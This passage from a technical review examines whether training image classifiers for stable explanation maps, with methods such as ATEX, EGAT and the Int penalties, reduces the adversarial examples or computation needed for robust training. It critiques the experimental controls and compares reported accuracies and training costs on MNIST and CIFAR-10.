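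changes, with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. Each change increases the overlap between the weights and the best classifier by at least $M-\varepsilon$, while the squared length of the weights grows by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. After $T$ changes the overlap is at least $T(M-\varepsilon)$ and the length at most $\sqrt T(1+\varepsilon)$. Since the overlap can't exceed the length, $T$ can't exceed the bound. With $M=0.5$, the limit is 25 changes for $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 196 for $\varepsilon=0.4$. These are changes to the weights, and the developer may check many more perturbed inputs that lead to no change. For logistic regression with gradient descent on adversarial examples, the number of iterations is likewise polynomial in $1/(M-\varepsilon)$.

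Training without adversarial examples can be much slower. With one data point at $(1,0)$ and starting weights $(0,k)$, gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss changes only the first weight, which grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. The first weight has to reach $k\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ for a margin of $\varepsilon$, so the number of steps is exponential in $k$. For $k=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, training takes about 100,000 steps. Charles and colleagues' lower bound, $\exp(k/(1-\varepsilon))$, is too high. For $k=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is more than 22,000 steps, but 19 are enough. Adversarial examples speed up training because they also shrink the useless second weight.

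In these linear models, the number of rounds depends on the update rule, the starting weights and the gap between $M$ and $\varepsilon$. Explanation stability can't account for any of the variation, because the explanations are perfectly stable in every case.

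## The experiment that stabilised explanations before adversarial training

Only one published experiment, in the ATEX paper, seems to have tested the claim directly. Tang and colleagues ran ATEX on a classifier for different numbers of iterations, gave each model the same amount of adversarial training, and then attacked it. Models with more ATEX iterations resisted the attack better, but stable explanations may not be the reason.

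### How ATEX works

ATEX starts from a trained classifier $f$ and fine-tunes a new model $g$, which should make the same predictions as $f$ but have more stable explanation maps. For each training image $x$, the developer does the following:

1. Average $f$'s gradient maps over noisy copies of $x$, as in SmoothGrad. This gives a direction $\phi$. A single gradient map would be cheaper, but Tang and colleagues consider it too noisy to use as a reference.
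2. Move the image a short way along that direction, forwards or backwards, to $x^i=x+\delta_1\,\phi/\|\phi\|_2$ with $|\delta_1|\le\Delta_1$, and compute the old model's output $f(x^i)$.
3. Draw a random vector $u$ and subtract the part of it that lies along $\phi$. What remains, $\phi_\perp=u-\phi\,\langle u,\phi\rangle/\|\phi\|_2^2$, is perpendicular to $\phi$. Move sideways from $x^i$ to $x^p=x^i+\delta_2\,\phi_\perp/\|\phi_\perp\|_2$ with $|\delta_2|\le\Delta_2$.
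4. Train $g$ to give the output $f(x^i)$ at the point $x^p$.

The loss for one image is

$$J(g,f,x)=L\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p}L\big(g(x^p),f(x^i)\big).$$

The first term keeps $g$ close to $f$ on the image itself. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs instead of the true labels. The second term stabilises the explanations, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

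The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the effect. Take $f(x)=x_1+2x_2^2$, with the image at the origin. The gradient is $(1,\,4x_2)$, which averages to $(1,0)$ over symmetric noise, so $\phi$ points along $x_1$. A step of 0.3 along $\phi$ leads to $(0.3,\,0)$, where $f$ is 0.3. A sideways step of 0.5 from there leads to $(0.3,\,0.5)$, where $f$ is 0.8, but ATEX trains $g$ to output 0.3 there. The function that fits this target at every such point is $g(x)=x_1$, whose gradient is $(1,0)$ everywhere.

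### Why ATEX needs no second derivatives

The obvious way to stabilise a map is to penalise the difference between $g$'s maps at $x$ and at nearby points. That penalty contains an input gradient of $g$, so the developer has to differentiate through that gradient to update the weights. This double backpropagation makes each update take more computation. ATEX needs only ordinary backpropagation because its loss contains only outputs of $g$. The only input gradients it uses are those of $f$, which doesn't change while $g$ is learning, so $\phi$ is a fixed list of numbers once the developer has computed it.

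It may seem odd that a condition on outputs can control a gradient. Suppose $L$ is the squared error and $g$ already agrees with $f$ at $x^i$. For a small sideways move, the output of $g$ changes by about $\delta_2$ times its slope in that direction. Averaged over random directions perpendicular to $\phi$, the loss is then about

$$\frac{\delta_2^2}{d-1}\,\big\|\nabla_\perp g(x^i)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $\nabla_\perp g$ is the part of $g$'s gradient perpendicular to $\phi$. If that part is small at many points around $x$, the gradient lies along $\phi$ at all of them and the map can hardly turn. The formula also implies that ATEX makes the gradient shorter, because it shrinks one part without lengthening the other. This side effect becomes important when one asks where the extra robustness came from.

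In the journal version of the paper, Tang and colleagues report that training took an average of 1.2 seconds per batch with ATEX and 6.1 seconds with the direct penalty. They attribute the difference to the Hessian, which takes more computation as the number of pixels grows. But double backpropagation doesn't require the full Hessian, so a more efficient version of the direct penalty might have narrowed the gap.

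Anyone repeating the work has to guess some of the details. Neither version gives $\alpha$ or the number of points sampled per image. Both draw $u$ from the uniform distribution "$U(0,\Delta_2)$". If that means every entry lies between 0 and $\Delta_2$, two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75, and most sideways moves amount to brightening or darkening the whole image. Tang and colleagues probably meant a range centred on zero, which would give nearly perpendicular directions.

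### Results against explanation manipulation

Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The classifiers were small networks with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and softplus activations.

One attack tried to draw the explanation map towards a random square of 5 by 5 pixels, and another tried to suppress the 50 most important pixels. Both were meant to leave the prediction alone. The baseline was a softplus network without ATEX, since earlier work had proposed softplus itself as a defence. The journal version adds the direct penalty as a second comparison. These are the results for the suppressing attack on Fashion-MNIST at a limit of 0.08, on a 0–1 scale of brightness:

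| Training | Rank correlation of the two maps | Overlap of the most important pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus only | 0.536 | 0.484 |
| Softplus and direct penalty | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| Softplus and ATEX | 0.686 | 0.702 |

ATEX made the maps more stable, although a rank correlation of 0.686 means an attacker could still change them a lot. The direct penalty achieved most of the same gain. On MNIST, the softplus baseline was already fairly stable, and ATEX raised the rank correlation in the same test from 0.705 to 0.783. ATEX did worse than softplus alone in one case, the targeted attack on MNIST at the smallest limit, where its overlap was 0.699 against 0.732 for softplus.

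Tang and colleagues set $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ equal to the attack limit. As the limit rose from 0.02 to 0.08, clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST and hardly changed on MNIST. They don't list the accuracy of the baselines, so the total loss of clean accuracy from ATEX is unknown.

### Adversarial training after ATEX

For the efficiency experiment, Tang and colleagues took a pretrained classifier and ran ATEX for several iterations. After each iteration, they made 50,000 FGSM examples from the training images at $\varepsilon=0.1$, added them to the original training data and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. They then attacked the fine-tuned model with a new round of FGSM. The comparison model went straight from pretraining to adversarial training, with zero ATEX iterations.

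They report that robustness increased with the number of ATEX iterations. They show this in one graph per dataset, but give no accuracies in a table or the text and mention no repeated runs. It's therefore hard to judge whether the gain was large, or whether it exceeded the variation between random seeds. The attack was also fairly mild for MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues had used $\varepsilon=0.25$.

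The description suggests that Tang and colleagues made all 50,000 examples before fine-tuning began. A fixed set goes out of date as the weights change, whereas ordinary adversarial training makes new examples along the way. Perhaps a stabilised model changes less during fine-tuning, so its examples stay useful for longer. Any such advantage could shrink or disappear if the developer refreshed the examples on every pass.

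### The number of adversarial examples never changed

At the start of their experiments section, Tang and colleagues claim that ATEX reduces the number of adversarial examples needed for "a decent defense performance". In their list of contributions, they make the weaker claim that adversarial training works better on models fine-tuned with ATEX. The experiment was designed to test the weaker claim, since it varied the number of ATEX iterations but kept the number of FGSM examples at 50,000. They also never defined how robust a defence has to be to count as "decent".

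They didn't vary the number of rounds of adversarial training either. Each model got one round, although they had argued on theoretical grounds that unstable explanations make more rounds necessary.

A lead at 50,000 adversarial examples doesn't show which model would reach a higher target first. The training set has 60,000 images, so 50,000 examples is less than one per image, and the experiment measured only one early point on each training curve.

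There is also no measurement at zero examples. Write $R_0$ for the robust accuracy of the pretrained model, $R_A$ for the model after ATEX alone, $R_T$ after adversarial training alone and $R_{AT}$ after both. The graphs compare $R_{AT}$ with $R_T$. Whether ATEX made adversarial training more effective depends instead on whether

$$R_{AT}-R_A \;>\; R_T-R_0 .$$

ATEX could raise $R_{AT}$ simply by making the model more robust before adversarial training begins. In the example above, replacing $f$ with $g(x)=x_1$ reduces the largest gain an attacker can achieve within radius 1 from 2.125 to 1. The added robustness may be small on real images. When Hahnemann and colleagues ran ATEX alone on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 10.6%, compared with 4.9% without a defence.

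### ATEX's own samples are missing from the count

The ATEX models trained on more than the 50,000 FGSM examples. ATEX also makes at least one new point $x^p$ for each training image. If an iteration is a full pass over the 60,000 images (the paper doesn't define the term), five iterations add at least 300,000 artificial inputs, six times the number of FGSM examples. These inputs don't count as adversarial examples, but training on each one takes a forward and a backward pass.

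The SmoothGrad directions may have taken even more computation. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues averaged 100 noisy copies of an image to make a SmoothGrad map. If they did the same inside ATEX, the directions for 60,000 images took at least 6 million gradient computations, compared with 50,000 for the FGSM examples. Six million would be enough for the attack steps of seven-step PGD on every training image for 14 passes.

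The experiment doesn't show whether ATEX plus 50,000 FGSM examples beats using the whole computational budget for adversarial training, because the comparison model got a much smaller budget. ATEX could improve robustness at every point on the graphs and still be a poor use of computation. The journal version reports batch times, but they don't help much without the batch size or a time for the adversarial stage.

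### No control for the extra training

The ATEX models also got more training of other kinds than the comparison model. Between pretraining and adversarial training, they saw more data, learned from another network's outputs and trained on slightly perturbed images. Any of these might improve robustness without stable explanations.

Perturbed images are the hardest of these to separate from ATEX. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\phi$, with a typical cosine of about $1/28$. Subtracting the part along $\phi$ removes only about $1/784$ of the squared length. Step 3 is therefore very close to adding random noise, at least if the entries of $u$ are centred on zero. The explanation makes a difference only in step 2, where the image moves along $\phi$ and the target output moves with it.

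A control experiment could skip the explanation and train $g$ to output $f(x)$ at randomly perturbed copies of $x$. If that worked as well as ATEX, the SmoothGrad direction would be unnecessary. Noise alone may not help much, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. But they didn't follow the noise with adversarial training, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit at that stage.

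The experiment needs a separate control for distillation. A model trained on another network's outputs may have different gradients from one trained on true labels, and FGSM depends entirely on gradients. Hahnemann and colleagues list defensive distillation, an early defence built on this kind of training, among the defences that stronger attacks still fooled. ATEX uses distillation differently, so it needn't have the same weakness. Training with only the first term of the loss ($\alpha=0$) would show how much distillation contributes.

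The output may also change less under attack simply because the gradient is shorter, since ATEX shrinks its sideways part. Tang and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier work that penalised the size of the gradient instead of its instability, but this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A model with equally short gradients but less stable maps would have been a useful comparison.

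The distances in the recipe also give reason to doubt that local stability explains the result. The sideways moves have a Euclidean length of at most $\Delta_2$, which was 0.08 or less in the manipulation tests. If Tang and colleagues used the same range here, a point $x^p$ lies at most 0.11 from the original image. FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.1$ can change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, which is a Euclidean distance of 2.8, about 25 times as far. ATEX would then stabilise the gradient in a small region around each image, well short of the points FGSM reaches, but the previous section's argument requires stability over the whole distance the attacker can cover.

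At this scale the stabilising term is also weak. With $\delta_2=0.08$ and $d=784$, the factor $\delta_2^2/(d-1)$ is about 0.000008. ATEX still improved stability measurably, so either $\alpha$ was large or the code scales the moves differently from the published formula. A developer can't tell from the paper which is right. Different scaling in the code would also weaken the objection about distance.

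### A one-step attack at both ends

Tang and colleagues used FGSM both to train the models and to test them. An FGSM test can't detect catastrophic overfitting. If this overfitting was worse in the ATEX models than in the comparison model, the graphs would be rising because of growing gradient masking, without any improvement in real robustness.

Testing with FGSM alone could also understate ATEX's benefit, if ATEX does reduce curvature over the relevant distance. In the two-dimensional example, a single gradient step gains the same amount at low and high curvature, so the two models would appear equally robust under FGSM although the flatter one is much safer.

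PGD from several random starting points would have helped to distinguish these cases, and was a natural choice given the argument behind ATEX. Tang and colleagues warn that a different attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed, and they argue that training for stable explanations leaves fewer directions in which an attack can succeed. A second FGSM attack tries a new direction only where the gradient's direction has changed, so it is a poor way to search for the directions that remain.

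### The journal version and the lack of a replication

Tang and colleagues submitted the paper to *Frontiers in Big Data* in May 2021, and the journal published it in February 2022. The journal version adds the direct penalty to the manipulation results, along with the batch times, and changes one rank correlation from 0.710 to 0.700. The efficiency experiment is unchanged, with a graph for each dataset, no table and no additional attack.

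No one seems to have published a replication of ATEX followed by adversarial training. Hahnemann and colleagues evaluated ATEX on its own, so they tested the explanation defence but not whether it reduces the adversarial training needed afterwards. EGAT, the method of Chen and colleagues, has no separate stabilising stage that could have this effect.

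## Experiments that add an explanation term to adversarial training

Other researchers have tested two ideas related to the ATEX claim. One is to add a penalty for unstable explanations to adversarial training, so that each adversarial example trains both the prediction and the explanation map. The other is to train for stable explanations with no adversarial loss. If stability makes adversarial examples more effective, the first method should produce a more robust model from the same number of examples. In most experiments it didn't, and the one large gain was over a weak baseline.

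### Adding the term to three kinds of adversarial training

Hahnemann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the broadest comparison. They trained three small ResNet20 networks normally on CIFAR-10, to a clean accuracy of about 92%, and then fine-tuned each with a range of defences at $\varepsilon=8$. They used Grad-CAM for all explanation maps.

Three of the defences were ordinary adversarial training. PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on the unaltered image $x$ and penalises any difference between the model's predictions for $x$ and for its adversarial copy $x'$:

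$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. MART trains on $x'$ and uses the same penalty, but gives it more weight on images where the model assigns a low probability to the correct class.

Hahnemann and colleagues then added an explanation term to each. For PGD-AT the new loss is

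$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x'),\,h_0(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is the current model's map, $h_0$ is the map from the original model before fine-tuning, and $d$ is the mean squared difference. The comparison with $h_0$ closes a loophole. A model that produced the same map for every image would have perfectly stable explanations, and they would be worthless.

They also tested RAR, the loss from *Robust Attribution Regularization*, which does leave that loophole open:

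$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1 .$$

RAR's second term sums the magnitude of each pixel's contribution to the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$. Hahnemann and colleagues replaced this term with the difference between the two Grad-CAM maps, so their results are for an adaptation of RAR.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three networks. Every adversarially trained model in it used examples from the same seven-step PGD attack.

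| Training | Clean | Attack on the prediction | Attack that also preserves the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| PGD-AT with explanation term | 69.6 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| TRADES with explanation term | 78.3 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| MART | 74.6 | 49.1 | 38.0 |
| MART with explanation term | 70.2 | 47.5 | 35.6 |
| RAR with Grad-CAM | 69.6 | 40.9 | 27.8 |
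| ATEX | 87.8 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 9.9 | 1.3 |

In all three pairs, the version with the explanation term has lower clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy under both attacks. (ATEX and CRC make no adversarial examples and come up again below.)

The attack in the last column has to fool the model *and* keep its Grad-CAM map unchanged, yet it succeeds more often than the ordinary attack. Every image on which it succeeds is also an ordinary adversarial example within the same limit, so the ordinary attack must have missed many of them. This is probably because the ordinary attack only raises the loss on the correct class, while the other attack steers towards the most probable wrong class. The last column is therefore the better estimate of robust accuracy, though even that may be too high.

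The pairs aren't perfectly matched either. Hahnemann and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images for the explanation-aware versions and 128 for the others. With 40,000 training images, the explanation-aware versions got 40 weight updates per pass and the others got 313. They also searched for the best learning rate and loss weights for the explanation-aware versions, and for TRADES they ended up with the smallest available weight on the KL penalty, the term that makes TRADES robust. These choices may account for some of the gap. The table is decent evidence that the explanation term brings no large benefit, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

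### The missing run in EGAT's ablation

Chen and colleagues report much better results for EGAT, the method whose generalisation bound came up in the section on theory. EGAT's loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{align}}+L_{\text{reg}} .$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary loss on unaltered images.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))+0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2$, with $x'$ made by PGD. It combines the penalty from TRADES with a consistency term for the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$.
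- $L_{\text{align}}$ compares the map with a greyscale copy of the image, which serves as a rough guide to where the objects are.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ trains on blends of two images from the same class and favours maps with few highlighted areas.

Only the consistency term in $L_{\text{adv}}$ concerns stability under attack. The alignment loss controls which parts of an unaltered image the map highlights.

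Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on two collections, each with four domains (sets of images from different sources). VLCS has about 25,000 photographs in five classes, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife pictures in ten classes, taken at four camera locations. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They then attacked it with ten-step PGD at a limit of 0.02 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

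EGAT had the highest robust accuracy in all eight domains. It averaged 56.5%, compared with 23.8% for the best of the seven baselines and 13.1% for training with no defence. Chen and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 37% in adversarial accuracy for 16% more training time per pass, but they don't name the comparison method in the text. The averages suggest that the 37% is in percentage points.

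These figures are hard to use because the baselines don't include plain PGD adversarial training. Most of the seven methods never train on adversarial examples, so beating them under PGD is no surprise. Even one attack step per image roughly doubles the gradient computations, so unless something else took up most of the time, such as loading the images, the 16% must be relative to one of the slower baselines rather than to undefended training.

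The ablation, in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of the loss, is more informative. These are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Domain | No defence | Full EGAT | EGAT without alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51 | 98.23 | 97.34 |
| LabelMe | 4.24 | 55.66 | 55.66 |
| SUN09 | 7.04 | 52.19 | 55.23 |
| VOC2007 | 12.96 | 45.18 | 47.59 |
| Location 38 | 9.82 | 54.52 | 54.33 |
| Location 43 | 16.37 | 48.34 | 49.60 |
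| Location 46 | 3.61 | 42.40 | 42.82 |
| Location 100 | 12.13 | 55.27 | 62.40 |

Without the alignment loss, robust accuracy rises in five domains, stays the same in one and falls slightly in two, for an average gain of 1.6 points. Guiding the map towards the objects therefore did not improve robustness overall, and at Location 100 it seems to have lowered robust accuracy by seven points. Chen and colleagues accept that a developer who doesn't need explanations could reasonably leave out the alignment loss.

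They describe the version without alignment as adversarial training alone, but it still contains the Grad-CAM consistency term. Removing $L_{\text{adv}}$ instead took out both the adversarial examples and the consistency term, and robust accuracy at Location 46 dropped from 42.4% to 4.4%. No run has one without the other, so we can't tell from this ablation whether stable maps contributed anything. Setting the factor 0.2 to zero would have answered that.

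Even that run would have measured robustness with only one number of adversarial examples. Training lasted 5,000 updates on batches of 32, or 160,000 adversarial examples if each image got one adversarial copy per update. Testing the ATEX claim would also require stopping training of both versions at several earlier points.

### A penalty that almost replaces the adversarial loss

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the oldest and most favourable result for an explanation term. It used class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The entries of such a map add up to the model's score for the class, apart from a scaling factor. This property, called completeness, ties the map to the prediction.

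Suppose that an attack changes the prediction from class $y$ to class $y'$. The map for $y$ must change by at least as much as the score for $y$ drops, and the map for $y'$ by at least as much as the score for $y'$ rises. After a successful attack, $y'$ scores at least as high as $y$, so the two scores together must have moved by at least their original difference. This gives

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big),$$

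where $I(x,y)$ is the map for class $y$. If the model gives the correct class a score of 6 and its rival a score of 2, a successful attack has to change the two maps by at least 2 on average. An attacker who can't change the maps that much can't change the prediction.

Boopathy and colleagues turned the left side into a penalty. Because the developer doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will aim for, the penalty covers every wrong class, each weighted by the probability that the model gives it on the altered image. In the version called Int, the developer searches for the altered image that changes the maps the most. In Int2, the developer makes an ordinary adversarial example and penalises the change in the maps between the original image and that example. They trained both versions with the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and again with an adversarial loss.

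Their results under a 200-step PGD attack, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training | MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 89.0 | 17.0 |
| TRADES | 88.5 | 17.0 |
| Int | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| Int with adversarial loss | 85.5 | 32.0 |
| Int2 | 84.5 | 29.0 |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 84.0 | 33.5 |
| Int, correct class only | 12.5 | 6.5 |

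On CIFAR-10, the explanation penalty without an adversarial loss beat ordinary adversarial training, and combining the two did better still. On MNIST, the penalty lowered robust accuracy by a few points. TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction but not in the explanation maps, did no better than PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the explanation penalty's gain there may come partly from stabilising the maps.

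But 17% is a very poor result for PGD training on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% at the same perturbation limit three years earlier, and PGD-AT reached 35.0% on a small network under the stronger of the two attacks that Hahnemann and colleagues used. Boopathy and colleagues' undefended network had a clean accuracy of only 76.5%, which suggests that they stopped training early. The penalty may help a model learn faster at the start, which would fit the ATEX claim, or it may only make up for settings that were bad for PGD training. At half that limit, PGD training and Int2 with an adversarial loss both reached 48.5%.

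Measurement is a smaller problem. Each accuracy comes from 200 test images, so the standard error is about three points, and the difference between 17.0% and 33.5% is too large to be chance. But the attack seems to have missed some adversarial examples. The undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy stayed at exactly 6.0% as the limit rose from 6 to 10, although a good attack should have brought it close to zero. For the defended models, Boopathy and colleagues checked that accuracy fell with a larger limit and with more attack steps, which is expected if there is no gradient masking.

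The last row of the table is for a version of the penalty that compares only the maps for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this version was hardly better than no defence. An attacker can raise a rival class's score without changing the explanation of the correct class, which is also the weakness in the ATEX theorem when the explanation is for a single class score.

RAR's Integrated Gradients penalty did no better on its own. On MNIST, Boopathy and colleagues measured 0.5% accuracy under attack for the penalty without an adversarial loss and 88.0% with one, compared with 89.0% for PGD training. Chalasani and colleagues proved that this penalty is equivalent to adversarial training for one-layer models, but the equivalence evidently did not hold for the network tested here, which had three convolutional layers.

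None of this reduces the number of adversarial examples needed. Int2 makes as many per pass as ordinary adversarial training, and Int makes the same number of altered images but designs them to change the maps. Since the maps add up to the scores, penalising changes in the maps also partly penalises changes in the prediction. ATEX's definition of stability ignores scale and has no such link to the prediction, so the success of Int and Int2 is weak evidence about ATEX.

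### Stabilising the maps alone

ATEX itself, which trains on sideways moves and no adversarial examples, did badly in Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments, as did CRC (Cosine Robust Criterion). CRC compares the maps of an image and of randomly perturbed copies by their direction and the distance between them, without searching for a worst case. Its models lost about 15 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Under the attack on the prediction, both methods kept about 10% accuracy, while all but one of the adversarially trained models in the table kept more than 40%. (The study's text gives both figures as below 10%, which is wrong for ATEX.) Under the stronger attack, ATEX and CRC kept 2.6% and 1.3%.

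These results include three of the four accuracies needed for the test in the previous section. Under the stronger attack, robust accuracy is $R_0=0.0\%$ with no defence, $R_A=2.6\%$ after ATEX alone and $R_T=35.0\%$ after PGD-AT alone, so ATEX makes adversarial training more effective only if accuracy after both exceeds 37.6%. Under the weaker attack, the threshold is 51.2%. Hahnemann and colleagues did not measure the fourth accuracy, which requires running PGD-AT after ATEX. That run would have been short because they had already trained the ATEX models.

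Their transfer tests come closer to isolating stability. They trained some models only on examples that change the map but preserve the prediction, then attacked the prediction. One of these models, a version of TRADES with explanation terms, learned from examples that push the map towards a fixed square. When an attacker tried to change its maps as much as possible, the mean squared change was 0.040, about an eighth of the 0.329 for an undefended model. Yet it kept only 9.6% accuracy under the ordinary attack on the prediction and 2.9% under the stronger one.

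Another version learned from examples that change the map in any direction. Its maps were about as stable (0.037), but it kept 20.8% and 14.7%. That is a real advantage over an undefended model, and a much larger one than ATEX provides. It isn't clear that the stable maps produced this advantage, because the loss also contained the KL penalty from TRADES, which keeps the model's probabilities steady on the same examples. Training also took a lot of computation, since each example needed 200 attack steps. Still, a model like this would be a better candidate than an ATEX model for a follow-up with adversarial training.

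Grad-CAM may put ATEX at a disadvantage, because Tang and colleagues designed ATEX for input gradients. ATEX did make the Grad-CAM maps more stable, reducing the change under the same attack from 0.329 to 0.098. But PGD-AT, which has no explanation term, reduced the change to 0.021. A developer who wants stable Grad-CAM maps would apparently do better to start with adversarial training than to use ATEX first.

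### Training time and the number of adversarial examples

The training times for PGD-AT and ATEX given at the start are for a single pass over the training data. The number of passes changes the picture a great deal:

| Training | Seconds per pass | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 91 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| PGD-AT with explanation term, 200 attack steps | 607 | 3 or 10 | 30 minutes or 1 hour 41 minutes |
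| RAR with Grad-CAM, 200 attack steps | 612 | 3 or 10 | 31 minutes or 1 hour 42 minutes |
| CRC | 120 | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| ATEX | 757 | 200 | 42 hours |

The explanation-aware versions have two totals because Hahnemann and colleagues report three passes in their main text, plus three more for the most promising settings, but ten in an appendix. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) repeats the times per pass in a chapter based on the same study, so there is only one set of measurements.

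The explanation-aware versions take longer mainly because they use more attack steps. In an attack on the map, the prediction changes early, but the map takes 200 steps or more to get near its target. Each step also has to compute the map and differentiate through it. With Grad-CAM this adds fairly little computation, because the gradients run only through the last layers of the network.

RAR in its original form takes more computation. With ten points along the path between the two images, a seven-step attack that maximises the attribution takes 70 gradient computations per image, and the developer has to differentiate through all of them. Boopathy and colleagues found that methods based on Integrated Gradients took at least four times as long per pass as Int, so they left these methods out of their experiments with larger networks. They plotted the times for the other methods but didn't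 state a ratio to PGD training. Int2 can't be faster per pass than PGD training if both use the same attack, because it makes the same adversarial examples and also computes maps.

The uncertainty about the number of passes affects the count of adversarial examples as well as the running time. PGD-AT made 400,000 adversarial examples in ten passes over 40,000 images. When Hahnemann and colleagues added the explanation term to PGD-AT and trained on the stronger, map-preserving attack, the model scored 36.7% under that attack, against 35.0% for plain PGD-AT. If this training took three passes, it reached a slightly better result with only 120,000 examples, the kind of reduction that Tang and colleagues predicted, but if it took ten, it used as many examples as plain PGD-AT.

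Even with three passes, the explanation term may not be the cause. The explanation-aware model trained on 200-step attacks, for a total of 24 million attack steps against 2.8 million for PGD-AT. It was also tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on. Under the ordinary attack it did worse than PGD-AT, at 39.8% against 45.5%. A fair control would train on the same 200-step examples with the explanation term's weight set to zero.

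ATEX probably doesn't need the full 42 hours. Hahnemann and colleagues took the setting of 200 passes from earlier work and didn't check whether fewer would be enough. Most of the time is spent generating the samples, and their code could not split this work across both graphics cards as it did for adversarial training. The reference directions depend only on the original model, so a developer could also compute them once and store them.

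However, one pass of ATEX at the measured speed takes as long as about eight passes of PGD-AT. A developer who ran one pass of ATEX first would have to cut the adversarial training that follows from ten passes to fewer than two to keep the total time the same.

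## Experiments that cut the cost without using explanations

ATEX is slower than PGD training, and several other methods are much faster than PGD training. Since 2019, researchers have cut the running time of adversarial training by factors of about two to fifteen without using explanations. Most of the speedup comes from fewer attack steps or fewer passes over the data, and some of the fastest methods train on more adversarial examples than PGD training does.

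### Fewer attack steps per example

Updating a network's weights requires a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each weight. The same pass can also compute the gradient for the input pixels with almost no extra computation. Seven-step PGD training doesn't combine the two this way, and computes gradients eight separate times per image.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used one backward pass for both jobs. For each batch of images, the developer does the following:

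1. Add the current perturbation to the images and run one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the pixel gradient and clip it to the limit.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all. The next batch then starts from the perturbation left over from this one.

The developer divides the number of passes by $m$, so the number of weight updates matches ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8$ and $m=8$, this "free" training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for training with no defence and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a twenty-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, robust accuracy was 46.3% for free training and 45.5% for PGD training.

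Whether free training saves adversarial examples depends on how they are counted. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) puts both methods at 205 passes, counting every repeat, so each trained on about 10.25 million altered images. PGD training took 71.75 million attack steps to make these images, and free training took 10.25 million. If every altered image counts as an example, free training saves none. But the eight versions of an image within one batch are refinements of a single perturbation, and counting them as one example gives an eightfold saving. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training to train robust models with less computation.

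Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM training, which most researchers had abandoned because of catastrophic overfitting. They start each pixel's perturbation at a random value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, take one step of size $1.25\varepsilon$ and clip the result. With $\varepsilon=8$ on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.1% under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts. It fell to 0.00% without the random start or with a step of $2\varepsilon$, so the method works only within a fairly narrow range of settings. It also does worse than training with ten-step PGD at larger $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=16$, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.2% for FGSM with a random start and 30.7% for PGD.

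Wong and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment needed to test the ATEX claim. They set a target of 45% robust accuracy, trained with each method for different numbers of passes, and recorded the fewest passes that reached the target. All three methods used half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero. The counts below follow from the number of passes and the 50,000 training images.

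| Training | Passes | Adversarial examples | Attack steps | All gradient computations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 0.5 million | 3.5 million | 4 million | 17.5 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 80 | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | 17.4 |
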